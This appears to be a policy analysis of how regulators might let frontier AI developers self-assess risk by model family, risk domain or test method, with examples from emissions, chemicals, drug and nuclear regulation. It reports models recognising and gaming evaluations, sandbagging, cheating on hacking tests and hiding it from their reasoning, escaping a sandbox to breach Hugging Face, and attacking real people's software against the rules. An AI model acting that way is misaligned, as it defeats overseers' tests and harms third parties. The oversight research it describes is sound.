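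In a similar case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported that month. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The company found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing that model separately. If a family permission had let it carry over the alignment results from GPT-6 Astra, it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra without noticing the problem.

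A sensible family permission would therefore let a developer share results from human trials in biology across the family, but require automated tests of behaviour on every model. Human trials are slow and expensive, and the little evidence available suggests that their results change gradually between closely related models. Automated tests are cheap enough to repeat, and related models have differed most in their behaviour. Sharing only the human trial results could still save the developer much of the cost.

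### Emission test groups and Volkswagen

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long approved cars by family. A manufacturer needs a certificate to sell a new model, and each certificate covers one test group for one model year. Federal regulations require the cars in a group to have the same number and arrangement of cylinders, engines of similar size, and the same kind of fuel and catalyst. The manufacturer tests the version it expects to pollute most and applies the result to the whole group. The EPA repeats some of the tests, and manufacturers later test cars that customers have been driving.

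This is the same idea as assessing the most capable model in a family, but engineers know much more about what makes engines pollute than AI researchers know about what makes models dangerous. The system still failed badly with Volkswagen. The EPA's notice of violation in September 2015 covered about 482,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Their software detected official tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

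Every car in a group had the software, so it made no difference which one was tested. Testing all of them in the same laboratory would only have produced more false passes. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. An AI model that recognises tests and holds back creates the same problem, and a family permission would extend its misleading result to all the other models in the family.

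The test groups also did not match the source of the error. The EPA defined them mainly by engine hardware, but the fault was in software and appeared in several groups. In November 2015, the EPA issued a second notice alleging that Volkswagen had also put cheating software in larger engines. If Tarn's training process taught both Heron and Wren to recognise tests, a regulator that defined families by base model could similarly investigate only Heron and miss the fault in Wren.

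The yearly expiry of certificates gave regulators leverage over Volkswagen. According to the EPA, the company admitted what it had done only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel cars without an explanation. The EPA could withhold that approval without first taking any existing cars off the road. A family permission that expired each year would give an AI regulator similar leverage.

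After the scandal, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars under conditions they couldn't predict. An AI regulator could do the same and also choose the model at random. If it fully assessed one of the flagship's three Heron relatives each year, it would have only a one-in-three chance of picking a single faulty model, but Tarn couldn't know which model to prepare.

### Read-across between chemicals

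EU chemicals law is more sceptical of families. Under the REACH regulation, companies must submit safety data on the chemicals they make or import. They can sometimes avoid a new test through read-across, which means predicting a property of one chemical from studies of a similar one. The law accepts several grounds for similarity, such as a common chemical group, common breakdown products, or a regular pattern across a series.

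The company has to justify the prediction separately for each property. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) might accept it for skin irritation but still require a study of harm to unborn children. This is a stricter version of the Code's risk-by-risk rule.

In 2017, ECHA reported that companies had used read-across for at least one property of 63% of the substances it had analysed. The agency accepts some of these arguments but has rejected many, and its evaluation reports repeatedly criticise weak justifications. A common fault is to show that two molecules have similar structures without showing why that makes them similar in the property in question. In 2015, ECHA published a framework that its staff use to check each part of a read-across argument. If the argument fails, the company usually has to provide the missing study.

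A regulator could demand the same kind of argument from Tarn. Tarn would have to explain why training the cheaper Heron model on the flagship's outputs preserves the flagship's refusals, and show results from both models that support the explanation. AI researchers often lack a theory good enough for this, so many applications would probably fail at first.

Read-across also starts from a study of the source chemical, which rules out the long chains of comparison that the Code leaves open. Companies can strengthen a case by testing the chemicals at both ends of a series and predicting the ones in between. But hexane, a common solvent, can cause lasting nerve damage, while pentane, which has one carbon atom fewer, and heptane, which has one more, have little or no such effect. GPT-6.1 Astra was similarly an exception between two models that its developer was willing to release. Tarn could test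 the largest and smallest Heron models and still miss a fault in one of the others.

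## Permission for a risk domain

Recent Claude models scored similarly on biology tests but differed widely in hacking ability and behavior. If evidence carries over from one model to the next well for some risks and badly for others, a regulator might do better to grant permission by risk domain instead of by model. For example, a developer with permission for the cyberattack domain could rely on its own assessment of that risk for every model it makes, while the default obligations would still apply in all other domains.

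### How a domain permission would work

Suppose Tarn applies for permission to assess its own models' cyberattack risk. It tells the regulator which attackers it worries about, who runs its tests, and how often outsiders have later found abilities that those tests missed. The regulator tests one or two of Tarn's models itself and compares the results with Tarn's. If the regulator grants permission, Tarn assesses this risk itself for all six of its models and any it adds later. This covers six of its 30 pairs of model and domain, and for the other 24, Tarn must pass the government's tests or use the strictest safeguards.

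The regulator's workload would be low. Five developers of Tarn's size would need at most 25 permissions between them, and they wouldn't have to apply again for a new model.

The main reason to divide permissions by risk domain is competence. The EU Code requires testing teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. As evidence of that knowledge, the European Commission suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Experts in breaking into networks may know nothing about growing viruses. Governments have the same problem. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design of the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI would need different partners to design a virology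 test.

The threats also differ between domains. Hackers attack every day, so evidence builds up quickly, and a software company can usually patch the flaw they used. Biological attacks are very rare, and nobody can take back a virus once it has been released. With loss of control, the danger comes from the model itself, which may behave differently during a test.

Developers can already adjust some safeguards by domain, as Anthropic planned to do in its version of Mythos 5 for biomedical researchers. A regulator could likewise let Tarn relax its cyber safeguards while the strictest biological ones stayed in place.

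The permission might save less time than Tarn hoped. If the government's tests take three months and run in parallel, Tarn still waits three months for the other four domains. It could release sooner only by using the strictest safeguards in all four. Tarn might also choose its domains selectively, as banks can with trading desks, so the regulator should ask why it left the others out.

### How existing lists divide the risks

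The number of permissions depends on who writes the list of domains. The EU Code lists four risks, and *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists five. The table compares them with three voluntary company policies: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (revised April 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (revised September 2025), and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026). "Yes" means the list has a separate category for the risk.

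| Risk | EU Code | ARI | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, with nuclear and radiological | Yes, with nuclear, radiological and explosive | Yes | Yes, with nuclear and radiological | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No formal threshold |
| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Under study | Yes, provisionally | Yes, as sabotage |
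| Manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

What a permission for a risk domain covers depends on how the domain is defined. The Code counts a model that autonomously creates or improves other models as a loss-of-control risk, while ARI gives automated research its own domain. Permission to self-assess loss-of-control risk would therefore cover Tarn's research agents under the Code's list but not under ARI's.

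Broad domains also make revocation less precise. Tarn assesses biological and chemical weapons separately, but all five lists combine them. If the regulator found a flaw in Tarn's chemical tests and revoked a combined permission, Tarn would lose its permission for biological assessments too.

Any fixed list of risk domains will leave something out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and most got close to zero for their commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The EU Code does require developers to search beyond its four named risks, for example for threats to critical infrastructure or dangerous concentrations of power. ARI would let the regulator add domains but never remove one. A permission system would need a rule for hazards whose domain hasn't been added yet. Under the simplest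 rule, no permission would cover an unlisted hazard, so the developer would have to report it and couldn't declare it acceptable on its own authority.

### ARI's plan for verifiers

ARI's blueprint is the most detailed plan that uses domains in this way. It is a proposal that would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a framework explaining, for every domain, how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results would force it to act, and when it would notify the government.

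Examiners would then ask two questions. The first is compliance: whether the developer does what its framework promises. The second is adequacy: whether the framework is good enough to meet the federal minimum standards. Private verifiers might eventually take on much of the compliance work, in three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination itself.
2. The government and one accredited verifier both examine each domain. The developer chooses the verifier.
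3. Two accredited verifiers examine each domain. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

Even in the third phase, the government would carry out a share of the examinations in every domain, so that its staff could still reproduce the verifiers' work. It alone would judge adequacy, a judgment that ARI says is "never delegated".

The government would accredit verifiers for particular domains, and a domain would move to the next phase only after an official certified that its accredited verifiers had enough capacity. Cyber examinations could therefore reach the third phase while the government was still the only examiner for loss of control. For Tarn, the second phase would mean ten examinations in each round, five by the government and five by verifiers. ARI doesn't assume that a good market for verifiers will ever exist, and the plan can stay in its first phase indefinitely.

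Several rules are meant to stop verifiers from pleasing the developers who pay them. Fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and none could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A large disagreement between two examiners would trigger a review. Agreement would be less informative, because two teams of virologists, for example, may well rely on the same faulty test.

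Under this plan, the government would accredit the verifier, Tarn's own conclusions would have no formal standing, and passing an examination would give Tarn no immunity from liability, so Tarn would not have permission to assess itself. But a permission system could borrow two parts of the plan. It could open domains to self-assessment one at a time, each once the regulator had people able to check the work. It could also let Tarn measure how well its models hack while the government decided how much hacking ability was too much.

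### Evidence on cyberattack

Hacking is the easiest of these abilities to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and the tester can safely repeat it. On 1 December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weak route deliberately left for models to find. Each model started with network access but no login details, and worked without human help. Its only instruction was to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

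| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public products. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. According to Zorz, AISI also turned off one Windows defence that worked badly in the simulation, and a router error let the models reach internal services directly.

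Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and a small network without cloud services or real users offers fewer ways to break in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The small number of runs also leaves the true success rate uncertain, since a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still succeed in 12 out of 12 runs about one time in 20.

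A domain permission is awkward when capabilities jump from one model to the next. If a regulator had granted OpenAI a cyber permission after checking its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, that permission would also have covered GPT-6 Astra a few months later. As recently as April, the best result on an easier AISI network was 3 completions in 10 attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview. A cyber permission should therefore have a capability ceiling. It could lapse for any model that solves nearly all of the developer's hardest tests, because those tests can no longer measure the limits of the model's abilities.

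Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous cyber abilities, found a less abrupt change. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, "Elite". The two sets of results are compatible because moderate gains at each step multiply over a whole attack, as in the eight-step example for model families.

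Outside results like these let a regulator check a developer's judgement soon after release. OpenAI rates a model Critical, its highest level of cyber risk, if the model can either build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly under the second condition. Such outside checks make cyber a sensible domain in which to try the first permissions. But once a model has reached the top level, the regulator mainly needs to know whether its safeguards work, and Zero Energy didn't test them.

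### Evidence on biological weapons

Researchers test for this risk by measuring whether AI helps novices with harmless work that needs similar skills, because asking people to make a weapon would be unethical. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the most direct trial, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with AI models or with only the internet. Together, the tasks resemble making a virus from genetic material.

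About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but chance could explain each difference. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean a 26% lower success rate with AI, to 2.62.

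Tarn couldn't treat that as proof of safety. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

The models have also improved since then. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what researchers at SecureBio and RAND found when they went back to the participants' conversations. The models had often given bad advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong way to join them. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so some of the reassurance in the original result came from mistakes that newer models make less often.

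Quick tests can keep up with new releases, but they measure the danger less directly than human trials do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. A developer can run it on every model, but no novice takes part, and the tasks come from ordinary science. A biological permission could combine both kinds of evidence by counting a human trial only for models that score no higher on quick tests than the models its participants used. Under that rule, the 2025 trial would presumably not count for any current flagship model.

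### Evidence on loss of control

Tests for loss of control are better at finding bad behaviour than at ruling it out, because a single instance shows that a model will sometimes behave badly, but a hundred runs without one wouldn't show that it never will. For example, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model tried to attack the maintainers of open-source software during testing.

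Large numbers of simulated tasks can at least help to compare models. Gooding also reports that GPT-6 Astra received 34 higher-severity flags in 54,218 simulated tasks, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one flag in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol. The gap is too large to be chance, and it suggests Astra behaved better in those situations, provided the monitoring caught both models' misconduct equally well.

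The absolute risk is much harder to estimate. Even if none of the 54,218 tasks had ended in a catastrophe, this would rule out only rates above about one in 18,000, at 95% confidence. A developer whose models carried out a million similar tasks a day could still expect up to 55 catastrophes a day. More simulations would tighten the limit, but only if the model treated them as real and they resembled the situations that matter.

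Developers also have less to fall back on if the assessment is wrong. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' plans against loss of control described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they could apply. A regulator could reasonably let a developer report its own tests in this domain without permitting it to rely on them.

### Risks that cross domains

In July 2026 an AI model found unknown software flaws, escaped its test environment, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) presents this event, known as the Hugging Face incident, as a milestone in autonomous hacking. It was equally a failure of control, since the testers had meant to keep the model inside the test environment. OpenAI responded to both problems by pausing some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened network isolation, monitoring and alignment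 training.

A risk in one domain can also change the size of another. Tarn's biological assessment may assume that Heron's safeguards are in place, but a thief who copied the weights could remove them. If *t* is the yearly chance of theft, *s* the yearly risk of a biological attack with safeguards and *u* the risk without them, then:

biological risk = (1 − *t*) × *s* + *t* × *u*

Suppose *s* is one in 100,000 and *u* is one in 1,000. With a 1% chance of theft, the total is about one in 50,000. If better hacking tools raise the chance of theft to 10%, the total becomes about one in 9,200. Biological risk has risen more than fivefold, although Heron is no more capable in biology.

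The thief could use any company's model, so Tarn would have to watch its rivals' cyber results as well as its own. The EU Code requires developers to set a security goal that accounts for what their own models can do. The goal must cover, among others, attackers comparable to ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That budget would pay for several thousand attempts on a network like Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The Code also treats a model that tries to copy its own weights as an insider threat, so the same security plan also covers loss of control.

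Deception has an even wider effect. If the Heron flagship holds back during tests, Tarn's assessments of it in all five domains may be wrong. Revoking the permission for loss of control would leave the other four assessments in force, while revoking all five permissions would also throw out the assessments of five other models that may not have held back. The regulator therefore needs to be able to suspend one model across every domain, even if it grants permissions by domain.

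ARI's blueprint addresses a similar problem with automated AI research, which could speed up progress in every other domain. Developers would have to report on it every quarter and within four business days of a material change.

### Filing a hazard under the easier heading

Suppose Tarn has a permission for cyberattack but not for manipulation. In a test, the security-tuned Heron model pretends to be a technician and persuades an employee to reveal a password. Tarn could call this a cyberattack and assess it alone, or call it manipulation and wait for the government. Some hazards do belong under two headings. Ricin, a poison made from castor beans, falls under both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties. Tarn would usually be the first to see and describe such a hazard, so it could choose the convenient heading without lying.

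ARI says that its standards would cover a threat whether it came from one domain or several. But the blueprint divides examinations by domain, so a cyber verifier and a manipulation verifier might each leave the fake technician case to the other. The EU Code comes closer to solving this. It accounts for one risk setting off another, and it requires developers to judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. It doesn't need a rule for assigning risks to domains, because developers have the same freedom to rely on their own work in every domain.

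A permission system could use a shared-risk rule like this:

1. The developer describes each hazard as a chain of events, from the model's first action to the final harm. It lists every domain whose abilities or safeguards affect the chain.
2. The developer can rely on its own assessment only if it has a permission for every domain on the list. Otherwise, the default obligations of the missing domains apply as well.
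3. If two domains set different limits for the same harm, the stricter limit applies.
4. The regulator settles disputes about the list and publishes its decisions, so that another developer can't reopen the same question.

Under this rule, Tarn couldn't clear the fake technician with its cyber permission alone, and it would gain nothing by calling the attack purely technical.

But the rule would make domain permissions almost useless if applied literally. Nearly every serious hazard involves some hacking or deception, so Tarn could hardly use any permission until it had all of them. The regulator could ignore a domain that contributes little to the hazard's total risk, perhaps less than a quarter. In the theft example, stolen weights account for about half of the biological risk when the chance of theft is 1%, so cyber belongs on the list. At a 0.1% chance, they account for about 9%, and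 Tarn could leave cyber off. This would give Tarn a reason to claim that its weights were very hard to steal, so the regulator should estimate the chance of theft itself or have an outside security team do it.

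## Permission for an assessment method

Under a domain permission, the developer chooses its tests and the regulator mostly judges the people who run them. The regulator could instead judge the tests, approving a procedure once so that any developer could rely on its results for the purposes named in the approval. Releasing a seventh model would not by itself cause any of Tarn's four permissions to lapse.

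No test is good enough for every purpose, so each permission needs a context of use, meaning the stated conditions under which people may rely on the method. Suppose Tarn wants approval for a test that measures hacking ability on 100 simulated company networks. The approval might say this:

| What the approval states | Tarn's network test |
|---|---|
| The question it answers | How often can the model take over an ordinary company network without human help? |
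| The models it suits | Models that can use a command line and score no more than 80 out of 100 |
| The elicitation it requires | Safeguards off, the best available scaffold, and 24 hours for each network |
| Its error margin | About 8 points either way at a score of 80, plus up to 3 points of ability that the test fails to draw out |
| What ends its validity | A score above 80, a leak of the networks, or a real attack that the test should have predicted |

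### Why the approval stops at 80

Suppose the law requires the strictest cyber safeguards for any model that could take over more than 30% of well-defended networks. Tarn's simulated networks are easier to take over, because realistic defences are expensive to build, so Tarn has to extrapolate. Earlier comparisons suggest that moving to a well-defended network divides a model's odds of success by 20. A model that scores 80 has odds of 4 to 1 on the easier networks. On well-defended ones, its odds would be 0.2 to 1, or a success rate of about 17%.

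The score is only an estimate, and the uncertainty grows quickly near the top of the scale:

| Networks taken over, out of 100 | Predicted success on well-defended networks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 3–7% |
| 80 | 17% | 11–25% |
| 95 | 49% | 28–70% |
| 99 | 83% | 41–97% |

A model that scores 99 has failed once, and one failure is very little evidence of how much harder a task it could manage. The highest score whose range stays below 30% is 83. The regulator subtracts another three points because outside experts, given more time, had got earlier models to succeed on up to three more networks. This ceiling holds only if the figure of 20 also applies to new models, which Tarn would need to check from time to time on a few realistic networks.

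A score of 90 would mean only that Tarn couldn't use this test to show that the risk was low, and would have to use a harder test or accept the default obligations. The test could still work for the Wren models after the Heron models had outgrown it. A developer can also reach the ceiling with little warning, as the jump in OpenAI's results on Zero Energy suggests.

The approval also has to specify how Tarn scores a run in which the model cheats. Every model in UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes tried to break the rules of the hacking tests. Counting a cheated run as a success may overstate the model's ability, while counting it as a failure could keep a capable model that often takes shortcuts below the ceiling. Repeating the run with the shortcut blocked is slower but avoids both errors.

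### The FDA's drug development tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal process for approving methods. Drug companies need measurements that show whether a drug works or does harm, such as the level of a urine protein that rises when the kidneys are damaged. A company can defend its choice of measurement in each application, or the FDA can qualify the measurement for a stated context of use under a section Congress added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 2016. The applicant for qualification, often a consortium of companies and researchers, submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence.

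After that, any company can use the tool within its context, and FDA reviewers won't ask for new proof that the tool is suitable. But the company still has to run its own trial, and the FDA still decides whether the drug is safe and effective.

The contexts can be very narrow. In 2008, before the process had its own statute, the FDA accepted seven urine measurements as signs of kidney damage in rats. It did not qualify a panel for people until 2018. That panel had six measurements, three of them from the original seven, and was qualified only for use alongside the usual kidney tests in early trials with healthy volunteers. An AI regulator could similarly accept a low score on a virology quiz as evidence that a small model has too little knowledge to help an attacker, but require years of comparison with human trials before using the quiz to draw any conclusion about a large model.

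The FDA's process for qualifying biomarkers (measurable signs of disease or injury) would be too slow for AI developers. The target times for its three stages add up to 19 months, and Anthropic, at its recent pace, would release about eight rounds of models in that time. Few have used the process, and fewer than ten biomarkers had been qualified by 2025. One likely reason is that whoever pays for the evidence can't stop competitors from using the result. A regulator that wanted good methods for AI might therefore have to pay for some of them itself.

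### The NRC's topical reports

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with a few expert companies that use elaborate computer models, which is closer to the situation in AI. A reactor vendor can submit a topical report describing, for example, a method for calculating how hot nuclear fuel would get in an accident. If NRC staff accept it, they publish an evaluation with a list of limitations and conditions. A power plant's operator can then cite the report in its applications. The staff don't review the method again, but they check that it applies to that plant and that the plant meets the conditions.

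Many of these conditions resemble Tarn's ceiling. Approvals of fuel methods commonly stop at 62 gigawatt-days per tonne of uranium, a measure of how much energy the fuel has already produced. An operator that wants to leave fuel in the reactor longer needs a method the NRC has approved for a higher level.

A regulator can also approve a method instead of deciding each case. Most American reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, and each new core has slightly different safe operating limits. Changing those limits used to require a licence amendment. Since 1988, the NRC has let operators calculate them with approved methods named in the licence and send in the results, without waiting for permission. This is probably the closest any industry comes to the permission Tarn wants, since the operator assesses its own reactor every cycle and the regulator has approved only the method.

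The NRC has also dealt with an error shared by many users. In 2009 it warned that fuel models approved before 1999 did not account for how uranium fuel conducts heat less well as it ages, so they could underestimate temperatures. Operators could keep running their plants while they worked out the effect. Federal rules already covered errors in these accident calculations. If correcting an error changes the predicted peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing by more than 50°F, the operator must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. The legal limit is 2,200°F, so a plant whose predicted temperature is far enough below that can remain within the limit even after a fairly large correction.

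That graduated response is better than an immediate ban, but it depends on knowing how large the error is. If Tarn discovered that its scoring program rejected some correct answers, it could rescore the old runs and see how far each model had moved towards the limit. It could not correct the scores this way if it discovered that a model had been holding back, so the regulator should then suspend the method for that model at once.

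### Verifiers' methods in the FRONTIER Act

No AI law approves an assessment method in this way. The closest provision is in the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. Under the bill's July text, an organisation applying for an IVO licence must submit a plan naming its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies, and explaining how it will keep them up to date. The plan must also cover subcontractors, staff qualifications and how the IVO would get developers to fix problems. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security must find every element adequate before granting the licence.

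The government would therefore approve methods as part of one IVO's overall plan. A second IVO that wanted to use the same test would need to have it approved again in its own plan.

The bill requires the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding that technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. The under secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. In that case, the IVO can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to apply. Following an approved plan would not be a defence. This gives the IVO a strong reason to report anything it suspects, and perhaps to overwhelm the developer with warnings.

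The weakness is that an IVO could lose its whole licence over an obsolete method. The text doesn't specify how many of its methods must be out of date, although the regulations could require corrective action first. Several IVOs would probably use some of the same tests, so one advance in AI could put all their licences in doubt at once. Very large developers, which must retain a licensed IVO, might then have none to hire. If the government approved each method separately, it could withdraw approval for an outdated test and give every IVO a deadline to replace it.

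IVOs would also have to apply an unusual benchmark, which according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A hacking test covers only part of the risk. The plan would need a method for measuring the benefits too, and it's hard to see what the under secretary would accept as adequate.

### Tests that stop working on newer models

Permitting an assessment method means assuming that a procedure that worked on the last model will work on the next. That assumption is already doubtful for tests of behaviour. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that suspects a test may perform below its ability or act more cooperatively than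 usual.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave as it would otherwise, so suspicion alone doesn't spoil a test. But it can make results very hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 60% of runs, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5.2%. If its successor has the same two rates but suspects a test in 96% of runs, they will measure 2.3%. The successor will look less than half as risky, though it differs only in how often it suspects a test.

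To correct for this, evaluators need to know how much suspicion changes behaviour. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Anthropic did look inside the model for signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% figure is lower than AISI's 96% partly because it counts only cases where the suspicion seems to have mattered. Neither figure gives an error margin for the method.

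Two methods can also give opposite results for the same model. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project run by people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They added more and more evidence that the target was a real person, then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when left to continue, it kept attacking at the same rate, and did so in every sample even with 16 pieces of added evidence.

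Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. An interview would have made them look much safer than observation did. The wording of the questions also mattered, because the gap between words and actions was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the person was real. Anyone approving a method based on questioning a model would have to claim very little about what the answers show.

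Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but the researchers thought this might be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often. An approval could set a maximum rate of test recognition, much like the ceiling on Tarn's network test, above which good behaviour would no longer count as evidence of safety. Bad behaviour should still count, and the researchers recommend treating it as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

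Mythos 5.2 would exceed almost any limit on test recognition. Its developer would then have no approved behavioural test for its newest model, which may accurately reflect the current state of the science.

Reviewing logs doesn't solve the problem. In AISI's study of cheating, models that had tried to cheat described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and often hadn't mentioned them in their written reasoning. AISI couldn't analyse the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at all because it lacked full access. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. An approval for log review should therefore last only a short time, perhaps six months, and require a check on each new model. Tarn would have to show that its reviewers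 could still catch misconduct planted in the logs.

### Gaming an approved method

The FDA can publish its tools because knowing the test doesn't change how a patient's kidneys perform, whereas a developer can train a model for a test it has seen. A low score on a test for dangerous abilities helps the developer, so it could train the model to do badly on tasks that resemble the test while leaving the ability intact for other purposes. The regulator should publish the procedure but keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly. It could also give the model a little extra training on similar tasks. If the score then rose sharply, the first result probably didn't reflect a lack of ability.

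A developer can easily choose test settings that favour it, and the choice is hard to call dishonest. The EU Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what attackers could do, but leaves many of the details to them. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for models released in 2025, and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported anything. OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts at some hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cyber tests. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. Unless the approval fixes the number of attempts, a developer can greatly change the result by choosing that number itself.

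Fixed settings go out of date, however, as people find better ways to use models. The NRC requires a plant to get approval before changing part of an approved method, unless the new results are essentially the same or err on the side of safety. Under a similar rule, Tarn could switch to a better scaffold at any time but would need approval for a change that lowered the scores.

A developer with several approved methods might also run them all and submit the most reassuring result. Suppose four tests of the same ability each have a standard error of 4 points, and their errors are independent. The lowest of the four scores will be about 4 points too low on average, even though each test is unbiased. Tarn should have to name its methods before testing and report every result.

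Finally, a developer could follow the procedure perfectly and still miss a danger. Tarn's simulated networks have no employees, so the test can't detect whether a model is good at tricking people into revealing their passwords. Tarn might present a low score on the approved question as proof that Heron poses little cyber risk of any kind. The developer should have to state the approved question next to each result. It should also have to report any danger it knows about, whether or not an approved test covers it.

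### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that all developers could use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing models by perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text they haven't seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a text of *N* tokens:

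log-perplexity = −(1 / *N*) × the sum of log(probability the model gave to each actual token)

A lower figure means better prediction. Researchers also call this figure pretraining loss, because they measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

Pachocki's case depends on the claim that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. If so, perplexity could warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test, which Tarn's network test could never do. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and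 monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but made three objections to a limit based on loss.

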